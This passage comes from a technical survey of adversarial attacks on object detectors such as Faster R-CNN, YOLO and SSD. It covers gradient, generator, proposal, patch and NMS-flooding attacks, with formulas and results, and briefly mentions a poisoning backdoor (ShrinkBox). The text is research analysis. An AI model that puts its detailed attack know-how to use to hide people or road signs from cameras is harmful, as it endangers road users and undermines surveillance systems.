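| C | 2.4 | 2.6 | +0.2 | (−0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.04 |

The detector already labels C as a clock, so the active set contains only A and B. Their gradients add up to (1.0, −0.2, −0.4). The largest entry is 1.0, so DAG multiplies the sum by 0.5 and changes the pixel values by (0.5, −0.1, −0.2). The lead of "clock" on A grows by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.30. The lead on B also grows by 0.30, which is enough to change B's label.

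On C, the same step reduces the lead by 0.24, and the label goes back to "stop sign", so the next active set is A and C. Because this can happen, DAG has to recheck all its targets at every step. Leaving out the fooled targets saves computation and makes the steps more effective for the rest. If A were the only active target, one step would raise its lead by 0.47 instead of 0.30.

### How far the detector's accuracy fell, and where the attack carried over

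Xie and colleagues tested DAG on four versions of Faster R-CNN, using the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007. The versions differed in their training data and in their backbone, the stack of convolutional layers that produces the feature map. Two used ZFNet, a fairly small network, and two used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. The table shows the mAP, in per cent, of the detector in each column under the attack computed on the detector in each row. R-FCN is another two-stage detector, here with a ResNet-101 backbone.

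| Attack computed on | ZFNet, 2007 data | ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 data | VGG-16, 2007 data | VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 data | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.7 | 61.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 78.1 |
| ZFNet, 2007 data | 3.6 | 22.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 75.9 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 data | 13.1 | 2.0 | 64.6 | 68.2 | 74.7 |
| VGG-16, 2007 data | 56.4 | 59.3 | 5.9 | 48.1 | 74.8 |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 data | 56.1 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 3.4 | 72.8 |

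With full access to the detector, DAG cut the mAP to between 2% and 6%. It needed 41 to 47 steps on average for the two detectors trained on the 2007 data. Both detectors had a lower mAP under attack when trained on the larger set.

The changes were tiny, with a root-mean-square size between 0.0015 and 0.0027 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than one unit on the scale from 0 to 255. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the change at random, the mAP of the VGG-16 detector trained on 2007 data fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Shuffling keeps the strength of the change the same, so the damage came from its arrangement.

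The attack transferred fairly well to a detector with the same backbone but different training data. The two training sets in the table overlap, but Xie and colleagues also trained ZFNet detectors on separate sets, and the attack still cut the mAP from 56.0% to 25.4%. It hardly transferred between ZFNet and VGG-16.

A shared backbone helped attacks transfer more than a shared task did. An attack computed on a VGG-16 segmentation network reduced the VGG-16 detector's mAP from 68.9% to 56.3% on a different set of images, a larger drop than any attack from a ZFNet detector caused. An attack computed on the VGG-16 detector reduced the segmentation network's score from 54.9% to 43.1%.

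An attacker who doesn't know the target's backbone can add together image changes computed on several models. R-FCN kept most of its accuracy under this attack, but the summed changes from the two detectors trained on both years' data lowered it from 78.1% to 67.3%, while the more effective of the two alone lowered it to 72.8%.

### Training a network to produce the attack

DAG runs a new search for every image, which makes it slow for video. Bose and Aarabi avoided the repeated search by training a second neural network, a generator, that takes an image and outputs the change in a single pass. They trained it against a Faster R-CNN face detector, penalizing it for every proposal on which "face" scored higher than "background". The formula in the paper swaps the two scores by mistake. On 600 cropped photographs of faces, the attack reduced the number of detected faces from 597 to 3. The task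 was easier than attacking a general detector because there was only one kind of object and it filled much of the image.

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, extended the idea to detectors with many classes and called their method Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA). They trained the generator on 5,011 Pascal VOC images to minimise the sum of four terms:

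- The first comes from a discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator to tell altered images from originals. It rewards changes that the discriminator cannot spot.
- The second is the distance between the altered image and the original.
- The third is DAG's loss over the proposals.
- The fourth is a feature loss, which pushes the backbone's feature maps towards fixed random values, mainly where objects are.

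UEA locates the objects by weighting each pixel according to the scores of the proposals that cover it. The feature loss is meant to help the attack transfer to other detectors. DAG's loss depends on proposals, and SSD, a single-stage detector, has none. But the SSD and Faster R-CNN models in the experiment both used a VGG-16 backbone, so Wei and colleagues reasoned that corrupting the features would damage both detectors.

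Their results supported this. DAG and UEA both reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 70% to 5%. On SSD, for which neither attack was computed, DAG lowered mAP only from 68% to 64%, while UEA lowered it to 20%. A generator trained without the feature loss still worked on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD.

UEA took 0.01 seconds per image and DAG 9.3 seconds. UEA's time excludes training its generator. Training it also requires full access to a detector. The speed helps only an attacker who has to alter many images, such as thousands of video frames. On a video dataset, UEA cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 43% to 3%.

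### Raising the whole training loss

The attacker can also use projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the detector's whole training loss, which requires no list of targets and wrong labels. In Faster R-CNN, this attacks the RPN and the second stage together. The detector computes the loss on the proposals for the current image, so the attack accounts for how they move as the perturbation changes.

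*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with DAG and UEA on one Faster R-CNN model with a VGG-16 backbone. The paper's own method, TOG, is a family of PGD attacks, and the version in this comparison raises the full loss. Without an attack, the model had an mAP of 67.4% on Pascal VOC. SSIM, or structural similarity, measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images.

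| Attack | mAP under attack | Time per image, including detection | Largest change to a pixel value (scale 0 to 255) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, full loss | 2.6% | 1.7 s | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.6% | 8.0 s | 6 | 0.999 |
| UEA | 18.1% | 0.2 s | 87 | 0.652 |

TOG, which raised the full loss, was slightly more effective than DAG and almost five times as fast, because it ran for 10 steps and DAG for more than 30. (R-AP, an attack on the region proposals, reached 4.8%.) DAG had the advantage of leaving the image almost unchanged. Chow and colleagues link this to its larger number of steps, and its rescaling and early stopping probably contribute too.

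UEA did much worse here than in its own paper. Chow and colleagues attribute this to having to enlarge the generator's images from 300 by 300 pixels to 600 by 600 for this detector. When they ran the detector at 300 by 300, UEA cut the detector's mAP to 3.9%. The distortion is harder to reconcile with the original paper, in which Wei and colleagues described their changes to the images as always imperceptible. They judged this by eye from examples, and an SSIM of 0.652 points to a visible change. Chow and colleagues suggest that the heavy distortion is also why UEA transferred best in their tests.

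Resizing undid much of DAG's effect. When Chow and colleagues computed the attack at 600 by 600 pixels and shrank the result to 500 by 500, the detector's mAP recovered to 46.6%, compared with only 15.1% for TOG. Enlarging the images weakened both attacks less, presumably because shrinking removes fine detail. A sign's size in the image changes constantly as a car moves, so a pattern as sensitive to resizing as DAG's would be of little use on a road.

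In the same experiments, a shared backbone design was not enough for the attack to transfer, which complicates the earlier finding about backbones. TOG images computed on Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of an SSD model, also built on VGG-16, only from 76.1% to 75.8%. But this SSD model took images of 300 by 300 pixels, and shrinking the images to that size weakened TOG even against the original Faster R-CNN, whose mAP recovered to 50.2%. Some of the failure to transfer may therefore come from resizing rather than from differences between the networks.

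Raising the classification loss also seems to work about as well as raising the box loss, as long as nobody has hardened the detector. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) ran 20 steps of PGD on a more modern Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 80.4% to 0.1% when they raised only the classification loss, and to 0.2% when they raised only the box loss.

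Attacking the two losses had different effects on a version of the detector that Li and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. It scored 69.7% on clean images, 51.8% when they attacked the boxes and 32.2% when they attacked the classes. The class scores are thus the better target against a hardened detector, which is a reason to keep studying attacks like DAG even though the full loss is easier to use.

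### Newer two-stage detectors

Recent tests of current detectors mostly use PGD on the training loss instead of DAG or UEA. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, reran five published attacks but left out several older ones, including DAG and UEA, mostly because their code was outdated or hard to run. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of many detectors trained on COCO, uses FGSM, PGD and a close variant of PGD.

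Attackers with full access to a standard two-stage model can still fool it easily. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), ten steps of PGD cut the mAP of an R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone from 33.5% to 0.02% on 500 COCO images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports a large drop for a standard Faster R-CNN under PGD.

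Nguyen and colleagues measured a smaller effect. Ten steps of TOG on the full loss lowered a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's score from 58.1% to 25.8%, and a single step lowered it to 48.3%. They reimplemented TOG in a different software library and warn that their results may differ from the original ones. They also limited changes to 10 units per pixel value, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment. But Li and colleagues reduced a similar detector's score to almost zero with changes of at most 8 units and twice as many steps, so the 25.8% is probably due more to how the attack was run than to any resistance in the detector.

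*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) combines the full training loss with DAG's focus on objects. The attack follows the gradient of that loss but changes only the pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently predicts, and it stops once the distortion reaches a chosen limit.

These attacks still transfer poorly to other detectors. The 2025 attack that nearly disabled the ResNet-50 detector lowered the score of a related detector with a MobileNet backbone only from 53.7% to 45.0%. Nguyen and colleagues tested EBAD, an attack designed for transfer, against a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN. They computed the attack on each of six other detectors, and the target's mAP fell by 8% to 14% of its original value. The most effective of the six had the same ResNet-50 backbone as the target, but two others with that backbone did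 no better than a YOLO model with a different one. The effect was generally even smaller on the newest detectors, and *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that attacks built for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformer-based ones.

Transferred attacks reduced detection performance most on small objects. In the older detectors, including Faster R-CNN, mAP fell 10 to 20 percentage points more for objects covering less than 32 by 32 pixels than for larger ones. Road signs are often that small in street images. However, these attacks could change every pixel in the photograph, whereas an attacker who can alter only the sign has very few pixels to work with when it is far away.

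## How are region proposals attacked?

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) has to change the labels of hundreds of proposals. An attacker could instead try to stop good proposals from reaching the classifier, so that a stop sign, for example, is never classified. Many models also share the proposal stage. Instance segmentation models such as Mask R-CNN, which outline each object pixel by pixel, use the same kind of region proposal network (RPN) as Faster R-CNN. But few researchers have tried this approach. Nguyen and colleagues list region proposals as a target of only 3 of the 23 attacks in their survey.

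Lowering a sign's objectness score may not be enough to hide it from Faster R-CNN, which passes the 300 highest-scoring proposals to its second stage, however low their scores are. If a proposal on a stop sign drops from 0.95 to 0.35 while most background boxes score 0.05, the second stage still receives it. The attacker has to push the score below those of hundreds of background boxes or make the box itself inaccurate.

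### Robust Adversarial Perturbation

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) tried to do both in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*. Their method, R-AP, slightly changes the pixels of a digital image, as DAG does, but it uses only the RPN's outputs, not the second stage's.

R-AP attacks only "positive" proposals. Proposal j is positive (zⱼ = 1) if its intersection over union (IoU) with some true box exceeds 0.1 and its objectness score sⱼ exceeds 0.4. For all other proposals, zⱼ = 0. The label loss is

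L_label = Σⱼ zⱼ log sⱼ

Minimising the loss lowers the scores of the positive proposals. Each score s comes from a sigmoid function, which maps a raw score to the range from 0 to 1, and the slope of log s with respect to the raw score is 1 − s. This slope is 0.5 for a proposal that scores 0.5 but only 0.01 for one that scores 0.99, so the loss acts most weakly on the highest-scoring proposals, which matter most. It also stops acting on a proposal once its score falls to 0.4, when the proposal may still be among the top 300.

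The shape loss attacks the four offsets with which the RPN moves and resizes each anchor:

L_shape = Σⱼ zⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ], with τ = 100,000

Suppose an anchor is 100 pixels wide and the correct width offset is 0.1. The width offset is a logarithm, so the correct box is 100 × e^0.1, or about 111 pixels wide. If the attack raises the offset to 1, the box becomes 272 pixels wide. Even with the right height and centre, its IoU with the correct box is 111/272, or about 0.41. Stretching the height by the same factor lowers the IoU to 0.17. The second stage can still tighten the box, but it uses features pooled over the wrong region.

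No offset could reach the target of 100,000, so the target only sets the direction in which the offsets change. The gradient of the loss with respect to each offset has a magnitude of about 200,000 whether the offset is 0.1 or 1. Since all four targets are positive, minimizing the loss makes boxes grow and move right and down.

R-AP adds the two losses without weighting them. The gradient of the label loss with respect to the scores is always below 0.6, and the gradient of the shape loss with respect to the offsets is more than 300,000 times as large. Unless the scores are vastly more sensitive to the pixels than the offsets are, the formula as printed attacks almost only the box shapes.

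At each step, R-AP computes the gradient of the summed loss L, rescales it to a fixed length and subtracts it from the image:

Iₜ₊₁ = clip( Iₜ − λ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ ), with λ = 30

The clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. Each step has a length of 30 spread over the whole image, so in a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, it changes each value by only about 0.03 (root mean square).

The search stops when no positive proposals remain, after 210 steps, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, drops below 30 decibels (dB). This ratio is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in brightness. At 30 dB, the root-mean-square change is about 8 units, more than ten times the size of DAG's changes. Li and colleagues chose this limit because lossy image compression typically gives 30 to 50 dB. In their experiments, every search ran for all 210 steps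 without reaching the limit, which implies that some positive proposals remained in every image.

### Does one attack work on every proposal-based model?

They tested R-AP on 3,000 random images from the COCO validation set. They computed a perturbation on each of five RPNs, taken from Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones. The table shows some of the results as mAP at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent. The last two columns are for models that were not used to compute the perturbations.

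| Perturbation computed on the RPN of | VGG-16 Faster R-CNN | MobileNet Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN | R-FCN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.2 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| Random noise | 58.7 | 46.5 | 63.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| VGG-16 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 51.3 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | 11.0 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 16.8 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
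| All five, added at half strength | 37.5 | 26.4 | 37.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |

When the attacker has the detector's own RPN, R-AP does severe damage without using the second stage. But we cannot tell from mAP alone whether the detector failed for lack of good proposals, because both stages use the same feature map, and a perturbation computed to mislead the RPN may also corrupt the features that the second stage classifies. The published examples include a person who goes undetected and an object with the right label in a misshapen box.

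The R-AP procedure works on every RPN whose weights the attacker has, but a perturbation computed on one RPN does much less to a detector with another. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't fully support their description of R-AP as a universal attack that works on models whose details are unknown. They reason that most proposal-based models rely on a few standard RPNs. Those models share the RPN's design, but each detector's RPN is trained together with its own backbone, so the weights differ. Using a related backbone didn't help much either, since the VGG-16 perturbation lowered the ResNet-50 detector's score from 59.5% to 47.9%, slightly further than the perturbations from ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 did.

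Adding the five perturbations together did the most damage to unseen models, but R-FCN still kept 78% of its original mAP and Mask R-CNN 72%. For each of the five Faster R-CNN detectors, the combination includes a perturbation computed on the target's own RPN, so it doesn't test the attack on an unknown model. The combination is also far weaker against these detectors than that perturbation alone.

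R-AP can't attack single-stage detectors because they have no separate RPN. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) mentions this limitation and presents a more general attack, which hides small perturbed patches in the background of the image. "Universal" can also mean that a single perturbation works on any image. R-AP isn't universal in that sense because it runs a new search for every image. Nguyen and colleagues list another proposal attack, G-UAP, that computes one perturbation for many images and makes the RPN misclassify objects as background.

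### Scores, boxes or features

The 2018 paper does not measure the effect of the shape loss separately. *TransRPN*, a follow-up from the same group (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021), does so with revised versions of both losses. The confidence loss, which replaces the label loss, now acts on every proposal whose IoU with its true box exceeds 0.5, even if the score is already low. The new shape loss pushes the offsets away from their correct values instead of towards a huge target. A third loss, the feature loss, makes the feature maps of the altered image as different as possible from those of the original.

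The table gives the mAP, in per cent, for perturbations computed on the RPN of the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN and tested on 1,000 COCO images. No pixel value could change by more than 15 units.

| Loss | VGG-16 Faster R-CNN (attacked directly) | ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN | SSD with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 62 | 41 |
| Confidence loss | 2 | 42 | 34 |
| Shape loss | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Confidence and shape losses | 2 | 42 | 34 |
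| Feature loss | 0 | 3 | 6 |

On the attacked detector, distorting the boxes was as effective as lowering the confidence scores, and it transferred better to other models. In direct attacks on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, the shape loss alone reduced mAP to 1%, and the confidence loss reduced it to 5%.

Combining the two losses gave almost exactly the same results as the confidence loss alone, probably because the confidence loss has a much larger gradient. The revised shape loss is exp(−S), where S is the sum of the squared offset errors over all the attacked proposals. Its gradient also contains the factor exp(−S), which is below 0.0001 once S reaches 10. The shape loss still works on its own because the attack rescales the gradient and uses only its sign. In the 2018 formula, the shape loss outweighed the confidence loss, so neither paper shows what the two losses could do when properly balanced.

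Li and colleagues suggest that the confidence and shape losses transfer poorly because they fit the final outputs of one RPN. They also present the feature loss as an attack on the RPN, but the VGG-16 version uses three layers of the backbone. The feature loss also works on SSD and YOLO, which have no RPN. Its success therefore supports the idea that different detectors rely on similar features more than the idea that the proposal step is a common weak point. Wei and colleagues' feature loss transferred from Faster R-CNN to SSD, which supports the same conclusion.

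The attack was also less fragile than DAG. Shrinking the altered images to as little as three quarters of their size restored little of the lost mAP.

A wrong box can cause harm even if the label is right. *ShrinkBox* (2025) demonstrates this by attacking the training data of YOLOv9m, a single-stage detector. After poisoning 4% of the training images, the attacker can make the detector draw boxes that are too small whenever a trigger appears in the scene. The mAP barely changes, but the average error of a separate program that estimates distances from the boxes rises from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. An attack on boxes can therefore do damage that mAP doesn't reflect. The ShrinkBox figures don't apply to R-AP, which needs no access to the training data and produces different errors. In a car that crops each detected sign for a separate classifier, a badly stretched box would also fill much of the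 crop with background.

### DPatch: a patch that attracts the proposals

R-AP is meant to leave real objects without good proposals. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) instead designed a patch meant to become the only region that the detector treats as an object. They had found that an earlier patch, which made image classifiers report a toaster, had no effect on Faster R-CNN, which still found the other objects in the picture. They attributed this to the roughly 20,000 regions that the detector considers.

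To train the patch, they pasted it into the corner of each photograph and replaced the correct boxes with a single false one around the patch. For a 20-by-20-pixel patch meant to be detected as a television, that box was labeled "tv". Every real object then counted as background. They kept the detector's weights fixed and changed the patch's pixels to lower the ordinary training loss. A low loss should mean that the RPN scores the patch high and everything else low, and that the second stage labels the patch as a television. After about 200,000 steps on Pascal VOC images, they had one patch to use on all images.

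On a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN, the television patch cut mAP from 75.1% to 1.0%. A patch with no target class cut it to 2.9% according to the paper's table, although the text gives 0. The target class made a large difference. A "cow" patch cut mAP to 0.4%, but a "bike" patch cut it only to about 25% and a "boat" patch to 33.5%. A cow patch 20 pixels wide worked almost as well as one 80 pixels wide. The bike patch was about equally effective in a fixed corner (25.1%) and at random positions (25.5%).

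Liu and colleagues then mapped the detector's regions of interest. The regions were spread fairly evenly over the image without the patch, but clustered around the patch when it was added. This fits the intended mechanism but doesn't prove that the clustering caused the failure.

They also reported that the patches transferred well between detectors and datasets. A patch trained on YOLO lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 1.7%, and one trained on COCO images lowered the mAP of a detector trained on Pascal VOC to 28%.

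*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) pointed out a serious flaw in these results. The training never limited the patch's pixel values to the range that an image can hold. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), no printer or camera could reproduce a value of 5. Such values let a tiny patch send a very strong signal into the network, which may explain why size mattered so little.

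Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3. DPatch lowered the detector's mAP from 55.4% to 9.2% with unlimited pixel values, but only to 39.6% with valid colours. The two results are not fully comparable, because the valid patches also had to work at varying positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels, whereas the unlimited one stayed in the corner. However, their own method, which raises the detector's loss on the true boxes, lowered mAP to 13.8% under the same restrictions as the valid DPatch.

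When attacked with DPatch, the detector often reported the patch with high confidence and still found everything else. The suspected cause is DPatch's training target. In YOLO, the patch falls into a single grid cell, which dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is already low, so there is little pressure to suppress the real objects.

They did not test Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues also raised the loss on the true boxes to make the patches in *Segment and Complete*, and those patches were effective against Faster R-CNN, although each had to work on only one image.

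Nguyen and colleagues later tested DPatch, but their result is less informative because they allowed only 10 steps, and by their account the method needs between 1,000 and 20,000. The patch lowered the score of a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN only from 58.1% to 54.4%. They also report that the patch works better when it is placed where the objects are, contrary to the original claim that its position doesn't matter.

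The detector's architecture also limits how far away a patch can affect objectness scores. In a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN, each score depends on a window 228 pixels wide, so a small patch in one corner of a 1,000-pixel image cannot directly change the score of a sign on the other side. It could only push the sign out of the top 300 proposals by creating higher-scoring ones, and non-maximum suppression removes most of the overlapping boxes needed for that. The published Faster R-CNN results for DPatch come from ResNet-101, a much deeper network with a wider window.

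### Attacks on both stages

More recent work on patches suggests that the proposal stage is a poor target on its own. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed patches on snacks and fruit in digital images to hide them from an automated checkout. They compared patches that lower the objectness score, the class score or the product of the two. Attacking the class score worked better than attacking objectness on Faster R-CNN, but the reverse was true on YOLOv5. Attacking both scores worked best on both detectors.

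Na and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra classification step in Faster R-CNN, which can still recognise an object after its objectness has dropped. Selecting proposals by rank probably also contributes, since a weakened proposal still reaches that step if it stays in the top 300.

*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) also combines the two targets, suppressing the outputs of Faster R-CNN's RPN and second stage at the same time. Faster R-CNN's average precision collapsed, while that of two YOLO models fell only modestly. The experiment doesn't measure how much attacking each stage contributed.

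An attacker without access to the model cannot compute any of these losses. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for aerial and satellite images, instead relies on the model's final outputs. Concentrating the search on key regions of the image clearly improved the attack on single-stage detectors but helped less on Faster R-CNN. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the attacker being unable to see the RPN's output. This is plausible but untested, and the attacker couldn't see inside the single-stage detectors either.

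## What changes when the detector has a single stage?

Faster R-CNN selects its proposals by rank, so it may still classify a stop sign whose objectness has dropped sharply. YOLO and SSD instead discard every box that scores below a fixed threshold, so an attacker only has to push the sign's score below it.

### Objectness as the target

Much of the research on attacking single-stage detectors uses YOLOv3. For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, it uses three grids that are 13, 26 and 52 cells wide. Each cell outputs three boxes, so there are 10,647 in all. A box's score is its objectness times its highest class probability.

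Suppose a box on a stop sign has an objectness of 0.95 and a stop-sign probability of 0.98, which gives a score of 0.93. If the attacker lowers the objectness to 0.45, the score falls below a threshold of 0.5 whatever the class probabilities are. The attacker has to do this for every box that fits the sign, including boxes from neighbouring cells and from the other two grids. Creating a false object takes only one background box, but its objectness and one of its class probabilities must both be high. For example, an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.6 give a score of 0.54.

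Newer YOLO versions have no objectness score to attack. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of YOLOv8, the part that produces the output, as "anchor-free" and split into one branch that predicts boxes and another that predicts classes. A box's score is its highest class score. The later YOLO10, YOLO11 and YOLO26 models work the same way. To hide a sign, the attacker must lower its class score without pushing another class above the threshold. SSD never had an objectness score either, but uses a "background" class.

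Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, give an example of a loss for these newer models. Their attack on YOLOv10 and YOLO26 creates false objects by raising

Σᵢ σ( 50 · (cᵢ − 0.25) )

Here cᵢ is the confidence at location i, 0.25 is the detection threshold, and σ is the sigmoid function. The sum is a smooth count of the boxes above the threshold. A box with a confidence of 0.24 counts as 0.38, one with 0.26 counts as 0.62, and one with 0.05 counts as almost nothing. The gradient is therefore largest for boxes near the threshold.

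### TOG: one attack, three kinds of error

An attacker can also choose the error by choosing what to put into the detector's training loss. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, keep the detector's weights fixed, write down a false set of detections O*, and change the image x′ until the detector's output approaches it:

x′ ← Π( x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, O*)) )

They write the loss of YOLOv3 as

L = − Σ zᵢ log Cᵢ − λ₁ Σ (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − Cᵢ) + λ₂ L_box + L_class

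Cᵢ is the objectness of box i, and zᵢ is 1 if that box is responsible for an object in O* and 0 otherwise. The box and class errors also include only boxes with zᵢ = 1. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight two of the terms.

For the vanishing attack, O* is empty, so every zᵢ is 0 and only the second term remains. The slope of −log(1 − C) with respect to the raw objectness score is C, so the gradient is about a hundred times as large for a box with an objectness of 0.99 as for one with 0.01. The gradient of R-AP's label loss is instead smaller for boxes with higher scores.

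The fabrication attack has two versions. The first raises the full loss for the objects the detector originally found. The second, from the later comparison paper by Chow and colleagues, reverses the vanishing attack to raise objectness everywhere. It reduced an SSD model's mAP to 0.5%, compared with 8.3% under the first version.

The mislabelling attack keeps the original boxes in O* but replaces their labels, and then lowers the full loss. The box and objectness terms keep the detections in place while the class term changes their labels. Chow and colleagues tried both the most likely and the least likely wrong label for each object.

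The table shows the mAP (%) on Pascal VOC when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 units, the same limit as in the comparison with DAG.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | SSD, 300-pixel input | SSD, 512-pixel input | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.4 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| Any error (full loss) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Vanishing | 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Fabrication | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
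| Mislabelling, most likely wrong class | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The vanishing attack was most effective on Faster R-CNN, so ranking the proposals gives no protection against an attacker who can change every pixel. SSD kept slightly more of its accuracy, possibly because it has a background class instead of an objectness score.

Chow and colleagues also counted the detected objects, because mAP values don't show whether the detector made the intended error. The count fell sharply under the vanishing attack, rose sharply under fabrication and hardly changed under mislabelling. When they targeted the least likely class, nearly all objects got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the intended one.

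In the first TOG paper, Chow and colleagues also trained a single perturbation for each detector to make objects vanish from any image. It cut the mAP of YOLOv3 from 83.4% to 14.2% and that of the larger SSD model from 79.8% to 46.2%. Training took 8 hours for one detector, but applying the perturbation takes about a millisecond. They call this a black-box attack, although they had full access to each target detector during training.

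### Two patches, on the object and beside it

An attacker who can't edit the image can still lower objectness with a printed patch. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2. They minimised

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_nps is a non-printability score like RP2's, but it uses the distance from each pixel to the nearest printable colour. L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patterns over noise. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, so each step tries to lower the score of only one box per image, and moves to the next box once that score is no longer the highest.

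People vary much more in appearance than stop signs, so Thys and colleagues trained the patch on many photographs of pedestrians. They pasted it at a fixed position in each person's box, with random changes in angle, size, brightness, contrast and noise. They compared three versions of the last term. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected in the test photographs, with the patch pasted in digitally. The share without a patch is 100% by definition, because they used the detector's own output as the reference.

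| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Lowers objectness times the "person" score | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

Patches trained only to lower the class score worked barely better than random noise. YOLOv2 computes its class probabilities with softmax, so they sum to 1, and lowering the probability of "person" must raise that of another class. One patch whose training objective included the class score came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch may not work on a model that has no teddy bear class.

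Combining the two scores was less effective here than lowering objectness alone, but Na and colleagues found the combination best on YOLOv5. The better choice seems to depend on the model and the training setup.

Thys and colleagues also filmed a person holding a printed patch. They report that it generally worked well if the person held it in the right position, but they give no detection rates. They say the patches don't transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

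Lee and Kolter, whose criticism of DPatch came up earlier, wanted a patch that hides objects without touching them. They searched for a patch P that maximises

E[ L(h(A(x, t, P)), y) ]

This is the patch objective from *Segment and Complete*, with YOLOv3 as the detector h, averaged over many images x and random transformations t of the patch. Every grid cell that overlaps a true box contributes to the loss, so the search favors patches that suppress all the objects. During training, the patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416 by 416 pixel image, covering about 4% to 8% of the area.

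The effect depends on the detector's confidence threshold. At the threshold of 0.001 used in the comparison with DPatch, mAP fell from 55.4% to 13.8%. At a more realistic threshold of 0.5, the patch lowered mAP from 40.9% to 7.2%. The paper's conclusion mixes the two thresholds when it describes a fall from 55.4% to single digits.

Some of this drop probably comes from the patch covering objects, since it could land anywhere. Lee and Kolter say that DPatch with valid colours, which left an mAP of 39.6%, was only slightly more effective than a random image. Much of the first 15 points of the drop may therefore be unrelated to the pattern.

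They then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam. It suppressed detections without overlapping the objects, even when the objects moved. It had less effect on objects further away and failed on those the detector was confident enough about. The researchers suggest that a sign on the pavement could hide pedestrians and road signs from a car, but they didn't test this, and a sign would have to be large or close to fill 4% of a car's camera image. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a drone test of patches meant to suppress detections of neighbouring objects. The researchers in that test couldn't find a single frame where the patches worked as intended.

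### Flooding non-maximum suppression

Most single-stage detectors use non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. Because NMS deletes only overlapping boxes, an attacker can defeat it by making the boxes too small to overlap. Two boxes 100 pixels square with centres 16 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.72. If both shrink to 10 pixels square without moving their centres, they no longer touch, and NMS keeps both.

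Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, built an attack on this principle. Its loss is the average, over all boxes of the attacked classes, of

(bᵢ − 1)² + ( wᵢhᵢ / WH )²

Here bᵢ is the box's score, wᵢ and hᵢ are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The first term raises the scores so that the boxes pass the threshold, and the second shrinks the boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, but that took longer and succeeded less often. Even the faster loss took about 22 minutes per image.

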